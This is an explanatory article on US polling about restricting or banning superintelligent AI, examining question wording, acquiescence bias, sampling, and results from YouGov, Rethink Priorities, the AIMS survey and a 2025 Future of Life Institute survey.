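# Public support for restricting superintelligent AI, and how the debate over control is framed

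## What surveys about superintelligence ask, and what their answers can show

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies have said they intend to build it, and some scientists, politicians and campaigners want the law to delay or forbid it. Since 2023 polling firms, academics and advocacy groups have asked the public about this, mostly in the United States, and majorities have usually favoured some restriction. The size of the majority depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence, the policies offered and the form of the question.

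### What counts as superintelligence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Pollsters' definitions vary more, because they have to help people unfamiliar with the subject picture it. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is a survey of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It described "superhuman AI" as AI that would significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, with examples including outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI. Respondents also read about "expert-level AI", which would only match skilled human experts.

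Other polls ask about less capable AI or leave the level of capability vague. *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) asked Americans about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours caution. It has one item on AI smarter than humans and another on systems more powerful than today's.

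A machine that outperforms the median worker at most jobs may still fall well short of the best surgeon or mathematician, and a ban on everything more powerful than today's systems would stop products that nobody would call superintelligent. Zhang and Dafoe's results give some idea of how much support depends on the level of capability a survey asks about. In their survey, 41% of respondents supported developing AI in general, and 31% supported developing high-level machine intelligence.

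### From voluntary rules to a permanent ban

The policies in these surveys run from promises by companies to a prohibition without end.

| Restriction | What it means | When development may go on |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary rules | Companies promise tests or limits, with no legal penalty for breaking the promise | Throughout |
| Mandatory safety standards | The law sets requirements that developers must meet | Throughout, for those who comply |
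| Pause | Developers halt work on more powerful AI | After a set time, or once rules exist |
| Conditional prohibition | Nobody may build superintelligence yet | Once stated conditions hold, such as proof that people can control it |
| Permanent ban | Nobody may ever build superintelligence | Never |

The open letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories to pause for six months. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, reprinted in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, calls for a conditional prohibition. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly backs the project. Labels in polling reports can mislead. The option that the AI Policy Institute labels "an outright ban" would have ended once research proved the systems safe, so it was also a conditional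 prohibition.

One person can consistently support several of these policies. Someone may want testing rules for current chatbots and a later ban on superintelligence, since the two policies cover different systems. People can also support a policy that isn't their first choice. A voter who prefers standards to a ban, and a ban to no regulation, can honestly tell one pollster that she supports standards and another that she supports a ban.

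Published totals show that such overlap exists. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list the research group maintained until January 2024, includes a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute. In that poll, 65% supported making developers demonstrate safety before release, and 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research. These figures add up to 114%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 14% of the sample supported both policies.

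### Question formats

The easiest survey question to write asks people whether they agree or disagree with a statement. But people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, a bias called acquiescence. Pew Research Center, a large US polling organisation, notes in its guide *Writing Survey Questions* that less educated and less informed respondents are more likely to do this, and recommends asking people to choose between opposing statements instead.

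Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, measured acquiescence with 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. They showed some respondents an original statement, such as that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump, and others its negation. Without acquiescence, the share who affirm the original should match the share who reject the negation. The shares differed on most questions, and the overestimates sometimes reached 40 or 50 percentage points. If acquiescence raises agreement with both versions equally, the midpoint between the two shares is the corrected figure.

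Hill and Roberts tested beliefs about facts, so their numbers do not apply directly to policy questions. They also point out that the distortion matters most for beliefs that few people hold, so it should matter less for a policy that really is popular. But they suggest that people who do not know how to answer may agree by default, and many people do not know how to answer questions about superintelligence.

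Support/oppose questions avoid asking people to agree with a bare statement, but they still present one policy at a time. A respondent can support testing, licensing, a pause and a ban in turn without having to choose among them, so the results don't show which she would give up first. This format tends to inflate support for anything that sounds prudent.

A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between stated policies, usually with "not sure" allowed. This shows their priorities but doesn't identify those who like both options or neither, and the result depends on which policies are paired. In the July 2023 poll on the AI Impacts list, 72% chose slowing AI down and 12% chose developing it more quickly. Four months earlier, a poll by the firm Public First included a middle option, and 33% wanted slower development, 39% about the same pace and 11% faster. The samples differ, and public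 alarm may have grown between the polls, but the lack of a middle option in the July poll probably explains much of the gap.

Longer lists of options also influence answers, because people tend to pick from what they see. After the 2008 election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. The economy was chosen by 58% of those given a list of five issues, but named by only 35% of those who answered in their own words. Respondents who read a list themselves also favour items near the top. Pew also reports that more people endorse an item when they answer yes or no to each one than when they tick all that apply. Anyone who wants to know why people fear superintelligence should therefore check whether respondents gave the reasons themselves or chose them from the pollster's list.

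Academics sometimes use a conjoint experiment, in which respondents see two invented proposals side by side and pick one. For example, they might compare an AI law with an international regulator and large fines to one with a national regulator and small fines. Because the features vary at random, the researcher can estimate how much each one raises or lowers the chance that a proposal is chosen. The design is good at isolating which features of a policy people care about, but poor at showing how many people want the policy at all, since someone who dislikes both proposals still has to choose.

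### Samples, margins and people with no opinion

A probability sample draws people at random from the population, for example by dialling random telephone numbers. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to answer surveys, often for small rewards. Pollsters weight the answers from both kinds, so that if a sample has too few young men, each young man's answers count for more. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the question-by-question results of its June 2026 poll, lists gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote as the weights, along with whether respondents passed attention checks. Such weights cannot correct for differences they do not track. If people who join web panels are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, the weighted results will still lean towards the views of people comfortable with technology.

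The margin of error describes the chance variation in a random draw. At the usual 95% level it is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{D\,p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of respondents, *p* the share giving an answer (0.5 gives the widest margin) and *D* the design effect, the price paid in precision for uneven weights. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 US adults about AI with a design effect of 1.67. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.7 points, and Annenberg reports 3.48. Many pollsters omit the design effect, which makes their margins look tighter than they are. For an opt-in panel the figure also rests on the assumption that the weighted panel behaves like a random draw. In no survey does the margin cover the effect of wording.

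Some respondents have no view until a pollster asks for one, and the results may not show this if "not sure" isn't offered as an answer. Eileen Yam of Pew told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that, when it is offered, the share choosing "not sure" on some AI questions runs from the high teens to the low twenties in percentage terms. In the 2015 Monmouth University Poll, 35% of Americans had read or heard nothing about recent developments in AI, yet only 1% volunteered "don't know" when asked how worried they were that it could threaten the human race.

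An answer made up on the spot can still be useful, since it may reflect a settled distrust of technology companies or of machines in general. But it depends on what the person is thinking about at that moment, including earlier questions. In a December 2008 Pew survey, 88% of people said they were dissatisfied with the state of the country when asked right after a question about President Bush, compared with 78% when asked without that question first.

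### Framing effects and menu effects

Two kinds of change to a survey question can affect support for a ban, and their effects should be interpreted differently. A framing effect is a change in opinion caused by stressing one aspect of an issue over another, or by describing the same thing in other words. A menu effect is a change in support for an option caused by changing the alternatives offered with it.

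| Ranking, from best to worst | People |
|---|---|
| Ban, standards, no rules | 25 |
| Standards, ban, no rules | 35 |
| Standards, no rules, ban | 25 |
| No rules, standards, ban | 15 |

Sixty of them choose the ban when the alternative is no rules, and 25 do when the alternative is standards. Nobody has changed their mind between the two questions, so the whole 35-point drop is a menu effect. Suppose the pollster then asks the first question again, but opens with a sentence on the diseases that superintelligence might cure. Ten of the 35 people in the second row decide that a ban would be worse than no rules, and support for the ban falls from 60 to 50. This drop is a framing effect, because those ten people have changed how they rank the policies.

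Pew's guide gives real examples of both. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question mentioned that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. In January 2002, 52% thought it more important for President Bush to focus on domestic policy than on foreign policy. When the alternative was "the war on terrorism", 33% chose domestic policy, although that option was worded the same way.

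### Whether to build it, and how to control it

Public argument about superintelligence contains two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether anyone should build superintelligent systems, and the other is who should control them, and by what rules, given that someone will build them. The Future of Life Institute combined the two in a single survey item, which asked who should determine "whether and how" to develop advanced AI. A respondent who names an international scientific body has said who should decide, but not what decision she wants.

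A conditional prohibition is partly about whether to build superintelligence and partly about how to control it. It bans development for now but leaves much of the decision to engineers, because proof of control would lift the ban. The Statement on Superintelligence also requires public consent, which the public could still withhold after scientists had agreed that superintelligence was safe.

Public opinion, pollsters' questionnaires, and the debate among politicians and companies could each shift from whether to build superintelligence to how to control it, and evidence of a shift in one is not evidence of a shift in the others. If public opinion shifted, the share of people answering "never" would fall when comparable samples were asked the same question over time. A rise in the share who expect superintelligence to arrive would not count, because people can expect what they oppose. In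 a questionnaire shift, pollsters would stop offering "do not build it" as an option, and their results could no longer measure that kind of opposition, however common it was. Politicians and companies would treat the arrival of such systems as given in speeches, hearings and bills, and argue about licences, audits and who can switch the systems off.

### The record before ChatGPT

Americans had views on these matters before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, though weak ones. In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 adults, which YouGov matched down from 2,387 interviews. They asked whether people supported or opposed developing high-level machine intelligence. *High-level machine intelligence*, GovAI's online chapter on the results, reports that 31% were in favour and 27% against, while 29% took neither side and 12% did not know, so more people were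 undecided than were on either side. The median respondent gave the technology a 54% chance of arriving by 2028, so they were not undecided because it seemed remote. When asked about its long-run effect on humanity, 34% expected harm, including 12% who picked "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", and 18% did not know.

In the same survey, 82% agreed that AI, robots or both require careful management, and 6% disagreed. Few people would argue against careful management, so an agree/disagree statement like this one can produce near-consensus even among people who split almost evenly on whether to build the technology.

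In 2015 and again in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Monmouth University asked how worried people were that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In 2023, 25% were "very" worried and 30% "somewhat" worried (Monmouth University Poll, 2023). *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) summarised this result as 55% who "say AI could eventually pose an existential threat", up from 44% in 2015, which is broader than the question Monmouth asked. People can be somewhat worried about an event they think unlikely, which may be why these figures are so much higher than Zhang and Dafoe's 12%. Stein-Perlman also suggests that Monmouth's description of AI, as computers "able to think for themselves", was relatively frightening. Monmouth used that description in both years, so it may have raised both figures but does not explain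 the increase.

The increase looks real. Monmouth gives a margin of error of 5.7 points for 2023, adjusted for the survey's design, and 3.1 points for 2015, unadjusted. Even if the 2015 margin is widened in the same proportion as the 2023 one, the margin of error on the difference stays under 8 points, and the rise was 11. The change was at the ends of the scale, with "very worried" rising from 16% to 25% and "not at all worried" falling from 27% to 16%. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good hardly changed, from 42% to 41%.

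Concern about AI more broadly rose later in 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) has tracked the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. It was 37% in November 2021, when the question was worded slightly differently, and 38% in December 2022. It had reached 52% by August 2023 and was 52% again in June 2026.

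## The 2023 pause letter and the AIMS survey: who wanted a ban, and what predicted it

While Pew was recording that jump, an open letter gave pollsters a specific policy to ask about. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. By 29 March, when Fortune (2023) covered the letter, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures. GPT-4 fell far short of superintelligence, so polls on the letter measure support for a short halt and are weak evidence of support for a ban.

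### Polls on a six-month pause

On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". It first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov found that 69% supported the pause and 13% opposed it.

That question gave only the signatories' side, so between 7 and 11 April YouGov tested three wordings on a new sample of 1,000 adult citizens, randomly assigning each person one. One group read the original question, and another read a bare version that didn't mention the letter. The third read the original plus a sentence giving critics' view that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with "enormous social and economic benefits".

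Rethink Priorities, a US think tank, ran its own poll on 14 April, using a question meant to be more neutral than YouGov's (Elsey and Moss, 2023, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*). The question referred to "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000 and included a short opposing view from other technology leaders.

| Poll (2023) | What the question mentioned | Support | Oppose | Neither or unsure |
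|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April, 20,810 adults | The letter and its fears | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April, about 330 citizens | Only the pause | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April, about 330 citizens | The letter and its fears | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April, about 330 citizens | The letter, its fears and its critics | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities, 14 April, 2,444 adults | "Some" technology leaders in favour, others against | 51% | 25% | 24% |

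YouGov concluded from its experiment that wording had little effect. But each group had only about 330 people, so the margin of error on the difference between two groups is 7 or 8 points. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, though it rules out a very large one.

Support under the original wording fell from 69% on 3 April to 61% about a week later. This 8-point drop is larger than any difference among the three wordings and is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Between the two polls, YouGov also switched from surveying all adults to surveying adult citizens, and it began asking about the end of humanity before asking about the pause. Whatever the cause, the same firm got results 8 points apart with the same wording, so comparisons between firms that used different wordings call for caution.

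### Why Rethink Priorities found less support

Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral framing may explain the lower figure. But YouGov also presented both sides in the wording that included the critics' case, and still found 60% support, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. If framing is responsible, the cause must be narrower, such as leaving out the number of signatories or attributing the opposing view to technology leaders instead of unnamed critics.

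Rethink Priorities also offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose, and another 4% said they did not know. The neutral option probably didn't matter much, since 20% of the people who read YouGov's two-sided wording also took no side. Among people who took a side, support for the pause was still higher in YouGov's poll (75%) than in Rethink Priorities' poll (67%).

The samples are another possible explanation. Rethink Priorities recruited respondents through Prolific, an opt-in platform. Elsey and Moss then adjusted the results with multilevel regression and poststratification, which estimates how opinion varies with traits such as age, education and party, and uses census data to predict how the whole population would answer. Their model did not include familiarity with AI.

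Later evidence suggests this omission could matter. In late 2024 the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI, gave the same questionnaire to 1,099 adults from a mix of commercial panels and 1,510 from Prolific. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66% of the panel sample and 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Prolific users also saw less risk in AI. They had more experience with it (64% had talked with a robot or AI, against 29% of the panel sample), but neither experience nor the usual demographic traits reliably explained the differences in attitude.

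The 9-point gap in that comparison equals the gap between Rethink Priorities and YouGov's two-sided wording. The comparison came 19 months later and concerned a different policy, so the match doesn't prove that sampling caused the earlier gap, but the comparison does show that the choice of sample alone could produce a gap of this size. Elsey and Moss checked whether having too many frequent internet users skewed their results by weighting on how often people go online, and the estimates hardly changed. Where infrequent users differed, they tended to be more concerned about AI, which is consistent with Prolific understating support for restriction.

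Rethink Priorities' other questions suggest that people did not need to be very worried about AI to support a pause. Elsey and Moss estimate that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, while 28% worried at least a fair amount. Since 51% supported a pause, at least 23% of adults must have supported one while worrying little or not at all. Elsey and Moss also estimate that 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, while 31% expected the reverse.

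### What the AIMS survey asked

The Sentience Institute asked about bans as well as a pause in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which it has run since 2021, mainly to track what Americans think about the minds and welfare of AI systems. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) covers 3,500 responses from one wave in 2021 and two in 2023. For the second 2023 wave, a supplement on safety and regulation, the institute surveyed 1,099 US adults between May and July. The sample came from several online panels and matched the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, 2023).

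Respondents rated how far they agreed with a series of statements, including three about bans and three about slowing AI down. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the same data, reports the averages on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agree, among those with an opinion | Average (1–7) |
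|---|---|---|
| Support for banning artificial general intelligence smarter than humans | 63% | 4.66 |
| Support for a global ban on data centres big enough to train AI smarter than humans | 64% | 4.64 |
| Support for a global ban on developing sentience in robots or AIs | 70% | 4.82 |
| Support for public campaigns to slow down AI development | 71% | 4.88 |
| Support for government regulation that slows down AI development | 71% | 4.90 |
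| Opposition to government regulation that slows down AI development | 37% | 3.40 |

The 63% figure comes closest to measuring support for banning superintelligence. The statement has no end date or conditions, so it reads like a permanent ban. But respondents could not choose a conditional ban, and some who agreed would presumably have accepted smarter-than-human AI once it was proven safe.

It is also unclear what supporters thought they were banning. Pauketat and colleagues left "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" undefined to see how people responded to the bare terms. Asked how many years away these technologies were, 34% of respondents answered that artificial general intelligence already existed, and 24% said the same of superintelligence. Some supporters of the ban may therefore have wanted to prohibit something they believed was already in use. The ban on sentience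 concerned a separate property, defined in the survey as the capacity for positive and negative experiences such as happiness and suffering. A machine could have that capacity without being more intelligent than humans.

The supplement repeated YouGov's original question about the six-month pause, and 69% were in favour, the same share as on 3 April. Comparing this with the 63% for the ban understates the difference in support, because Pauketat and colleagues calculated support for the pause as a share of all respondents, but agreement with the ban as a share of those who had an opinion. If one in ten respondents had no opinion on the ban, agreement would fall to 57% of the whole sample, and the gap would grow from 6 points to 12.

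### How much of the agreement is acquiescence?

All three ban statements begin with "I support", so respondents' tendency to agree with survey statements (acquiescence) will have inflated the results. The statements about slowing AI down allow a rough check on this effect, because the survey asked about both support for and opposition to the same regulation.

On a scale from 1 to 7, support for regulation that slows AI averaged 4.90 and opposition to it averaged 3.40. Reversing the opposition score gives 8 − 3.40 = 4.60. Averaging 4.90 and 4.60, as in Hill and Roberts' midpoint method, gives a corrected estimate of 4.75, so acquiescence (the tendency to agree with any statement) added about 0.15 to the average for support. The corrected estimate is still clearly above 4, the middle of the scale.

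The percentages are harder to interpret because 71% agreed with the supportive statement and 37% with the opposing one, which adds up to 108%. Pauketat and colleagues excluded people with no opinion separately for each statement, so the two percentages may describe different groups. If they described the same group, at least 8% of it would have agreed with two contradictory statements. With different groups, there may be no overlap. Suppose that out of 100 people, 90 have a view on the first statement and 64 of them agree, while 80 have a view on the second and 30 of them agree. This gives roughly the published percentages, but the 64 and the 30 could be 94 different people, none of whom agreed with both statements.

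The averages largely avoid this difficulty. Bullock and colleagues kept 1,098 of the 1,099 respondents in their analysis, so they must have given people without an opinion a score, most likely the middle one. Since the averages also show a gap, some acquiescence is the most likely explanation, although a few people probably misread the awkwardly worded statement "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development."

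If the two percentages shared a base, the same midpoint method would cut support for regulation from 71% to 67%. The same 4-point cut would lower support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI from 63% to 59%. The true correction for the ban could be larger, since fewer people probably had a settled view on artificial general intelligence than on regulation.

The questions surrounding an item may affect answers at least as much as acquiescence does. In the main AIMS survey of 2023, which focused on how people should treat AI systems, 62% supported a ban on developing artificial sentience. In the supplement, which focused on safety and risk, 70% did. The institute did not assign people to the two surveys at random, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but an 8-point difference is too large to attribute to chance. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that the supplement's focus on risk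 may have steered respondents.

### What predicted support for a ban

Bullock and colleagues studied how people who favoured restriction differed from those who did not. They averaged responses to the three statements on slowing AI into one score, reversing the scoring of the statement that opposed it, and averaged responses to the three statements on bans into another. They then used regression to predict each score. Regression estimates how much a score differs between people who differ in one characteristic but are alike in the others included in the analysis.

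Age, gender, income, education, ethnicity, political orientation and exposure to AI together explained 8% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 6% of the variation in support for bans. Knowing these facts about someone would therefore hardly help in guessing whether they wanted a ban. Older people and women were slightly more in favour of both slowing AI and bans. Conservatives were slightly more in favour of bans but no different on slowing AI, and education made no difference to either.

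Next they added three kinds of trust to the model. Trust in government combined a direct question about trust with two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI and to enforce the rules. Trust in companies combined questions about whether people trust companies in general, whether the creators of language models put safety over profits, and whether AI developers can control what they make. Trust in AI averaged people's trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing programs. The model then explained 28% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 20% of the variation in support for bans.

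Finally, they added perceived risk, the average response to four statements. One was that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and the other three were that robots and AIs may harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations. The explained share rose to 46% for both policies.

| Predictor | Slowing AI, without perceived risk | Bans, without perceived risk | Slowing AI, with perceived risk | Bans, with perceived risk |
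|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | | 0.49 | 0.59 |

These coefficients are standardised, which means each predictor is measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely answers spread around their average) so that predictors can be compared. The 0.59 means that if two people differ by one standard deviation in perceived risk and are otherwise alike, their predicted support for bans differs by 0.59 of a standard deviation. On the original scale, someone who scores 1.6 points higher on perceived risk is predicted to score almost 1 point higher on support for bans and about three quarters of a point higher on support for slowing AI.

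The order in which the predictors entered the model makes trust look more important than it is. Perceived risk and support for bans have a correlation of 0.64, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Perceived risk alone would therefore explain 41% of the variation in support for bans (0.64 squared). Trust, demographics and the other predictors together add only about 5 percentage points. For support for slowing AI, perceived risk alone would explain 36%, and the other predictors add about 10 points.

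Trust in AI companies stops predicting opinion on bans once the model includes perceived risk. Bullock and colleagues suggest that people who trust the companies see less danger and therefore less need for a ban. The data are equally consistent with the reverse order, in which people distrust the companies because they find AI dangerous.

Taken alone, the measure of trust in government used by Bullock and colleagues has almost no correlation with support for slowing AI (−0.05) or for bans (−0.01), although their summary says that people with higher trust in government favour regulation. Answers to the direct question about trusting governments with AI correlate negatively with both (−0.28 and −0.20), so people who expressed that trust were on the whole less keen on restriction.

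The coefficient for trust in government turns positive in the regression because people who trust governments with AI also tend to trust companies and the technology itself. Among people with the same levels of trust in companies and in AI, those who trust government more also support restriction more. Part of this association probably reflects a belief that restriction would work, since two of the three government questions are about power and enforcement. When Bullock and colleagues reran the full model with only the direct question about trust, the coefficient fell to 0.08 for both policies.

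### Does perceived risk cause support for a ban?

Bullock and colleagues worded their hypotheses as causal claims (for example, that perceived risks "increase the support of stronger AI regulations") and marked nearly all of them as supported. They acknowledge as a limitation that they could not test causal relationships with these data, which came from a single questionnaire that each person filled in once. Someone may want a ban because AI frightens them, or may describe AI as frightening because they already want a ban. A general distrust of new technology could also produce both answers.

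The correlation is also hard to interpret because the questions on perceived risk are close in meaning to the questions on bans. It would be odd to agree that AI is likely to cause human extinction but oppose banning AI smarter than humans, so part of the correlation may come only from people trying to be consistent.

In AIMS, 48% of those with an opinion agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Elsey and Moss asked how likely this was within a stated period, and estimated that 9% of adults thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50. The AIMS statement set no time limit, which could explain some of the difference. But many people who agreed with it were probably expressing general unease about AI rather than making a forecast. If so, the risk questions and the ban questions partly measure the same feeling.

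Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements whatever they say, would also strengthen the correlation. Agreeing with any of the four risk statements or three ban statements counts against AI, so people who habitually agree score high on both. One of the three statements on slowing AI is worded the other way, which weakens this effect and may be one reason perceived risk predicts support for bans better than support for slowing AI. Bullock and colleagues checked for such distortions with a standard test of whether a single factor explains most of the variation in all the answers. The largest factor accounted for 37%, below the customary limit of 50%, though they caution that the test is not definitive.

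Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, is less likely to explain the link between trust in AI and support for bans. The trust statements all begin with "I trust", so people with this tendency would score high on both measures, which would push the correlation upwards. The observed correlation is negative (−0.38), and it would probably be more strongly negative without acquiescence.

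Elsey and Moss also found an association between perceived risk and support for restriction, using different questions and a different sample. People who expected more harm from AI, worried more about it, or thought extinction within 50 years more likely were more supportive of a pause. People who clearly expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose one. The AIMS result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of wording, but the direction of causation remains unclear.

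Fear of extinction cannot fully explain support for restricting AI, because older people are less fearful but more supportive. In YouGov's poll of 7–11 April, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Elsey and Moss found that the oldest group was the most supportive of a pause, even though older people in their survey also thought extinction less likely. In AIMS, older people remained slightly more favourable to slowing AI and to bans after Bullock and colleagues controlled for perceived risk. Women were also less likely than men to expect AI to become more intelligent than people, but more likely to want a pause.

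An experiment could test the causal claim directly by raising perceived risk in a randomly chosen group and comparing that group's support for a ban with everyone else's. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) covers another kind of evidence, people's own explanations. Bullock and colleagues also warn that the relationship may differ outside the United States, which a later experiment in seven countries helps to examine.

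### Later AIMS waves

The published AIMS results track support for one ban over several years, a ban on sentient AI. Support in the main survey was 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024. Each 4-point rise is about as large as the margin of error for a difference between two waves, but the total rise of 8 points is clearly larger. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports that Americans also came to see AI as more threatening between 2021 and 2023. This fits the idea that perceived risk drives support for bans, but two trends rising together over two years are weak evidence for it.

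The 63% support for banning AI smarter than humans does not come from such a series. Pauketat and colleagues designed the 2023 supplement as a one-off, and Americans answered it in the middle of that year, within months of GPT-4's release. Pauketat (2026) mentions in *2025 End of Year Summary* that the institute ran another main wave and a new supplement in 2025, but does not give their results.

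## The 2025 Future of Life Institute survey: the reasons people give, and a prohibition with conditions

In the 2023 AIMS survey, people who saw more danger in AI were more supportive of bans, but the survey didn't cover their reasons. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey in which 2,000 US adults judged specific arguments for and against building superintelligence. The institute published the results on 19 October, three days before launching a campaign for a prohibition.

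### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" on its safety and control, and "strong public buy-in". A preamble lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security risks and human extinction.

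The Statement does not specify which scientists must agree, how large the public majority must be, or who would judge whether the two conditions had been met. In October 2025 TIME reported that the organisers kept the text minimal to attract a wide range of signers.

O'Brien (2025) reports in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* that the Statement's signers included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and several evangelical leaders. The organisers recruited the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck partly to reach supporters of President Trump, whose staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, also wrote to the heads of all the major US AI developers but did not expect them to sign. No major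 company had heeded the institute's 2023 pause letter. One OpenAI employee, Leo Gao, did sign the Statement.

Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time the Future of Life Institute sent out its October newsletter, and the total later reached 71,390. Because people choose whether to sign a petition, these numbers can't show what share of the public agrees, which is why the survey mattered to the campaign. The Statement's stated aim is to create "common knowledge" of opposition, so that people who oppose a rush to superintelligence know how many others do too. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told TIME that people already held these beliefs but did not feel free to voice them. A poll showing a majority against superintelligence serves that aim, so the institute, as its sponsor, had an interest in the result.

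### What the two conditions do

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a requirement for adequate safety measures. How much the Statement differs from a ban depends on how long its conditions take to meet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) turns the Statement into a proposed treaty that might postpone superintelligence for decades. The paper concedes that the treaty would forgo some benefits of AI, give up the US lead in the technology and create some risk of authoritarian abuse.

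Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, objected more to the conditions than to the prohibition. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball said he would have kept quiet about a statement that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He worried about the phrase "until proven safe" because he did not see how existing research could continue under such a rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised because he had assumed the organisers added the clause as a concession to people like Ball.

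Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks developers can at most reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If he is right, strictly requiring proof would amount to a permanent ban. The Statement sets a looser requirement, scientific consensus, but many people who summarise it describe the requirement as proof.

### How the survey worked

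The polling firm Bryson Gillette, which polled on the subject again in 2026, ran the survey online from 29 September to 5 October 2025. In its report for the Future of Life Institute, the firm states that it reached respondents by text message and through a panel, selected all of them randomly and weighted the sample to match the national population. It does not explain how people had joined the panel.

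The firm gives a margin of error of 2.2 points, which is the standard figure for a simple random sample of 2,000 and so includes no allowance for weighting. If the survey had the same design effect as the Annenberg Public Policy Center's AI survey (1.67), the margin would be 2.8 points.

Respondents first read a description of expert-level AI and rated reasons for and against developing it. They then read a description of superhuman AI, with examples of what it could do, such as making scientific discoveries beyond human reach and better managing global shipping. They also read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI, and that many AI researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within "months or even weeks". The description ended by noting that proponents expected "enormous benefits" while critics warned of "extreme risks".

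### Reasons for and against building it

Respondents rated each of six benefits on a scale from a very good to a very bad reason to develop superhuman AI. They rated six risks on the same scale, as reasons not to develop it.

| Benefit | Good reason to build | Risk | Good reason not to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving all major scientific challenges | 67% | Potential human extinction | 66% |
| Creating abundance and ending scarcity | 66% | AI becoming impossible to control | 66% |
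| Competing with other countries | 59% | AI replacing human decision-making | 65% |
| Ending disease, ageing and death | 58% | Power concentrated in whoever creates it | 65% |
| Exploring and colonising space | 56% | AI improving itself beyond human intervention | 64% |
| Expanding human capabilities and consciousness | 53% | Transformation of human society and values | 61% |

Five of the six risks in the survey are within 2 points of each other, too close to rank, although the Future of Life Institute named "replacement" and "extinction" as the top reasons against development. Responses differed more across the benefits, and respondents were clearly more impressed by scientific progress than by expanded consciousness.

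Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is remote can still call it a good reason not to build superintelligent AI. In a YouGov poll of March 2025, which the institute cites, 37% of US adults were concerned that AI could end the human race.

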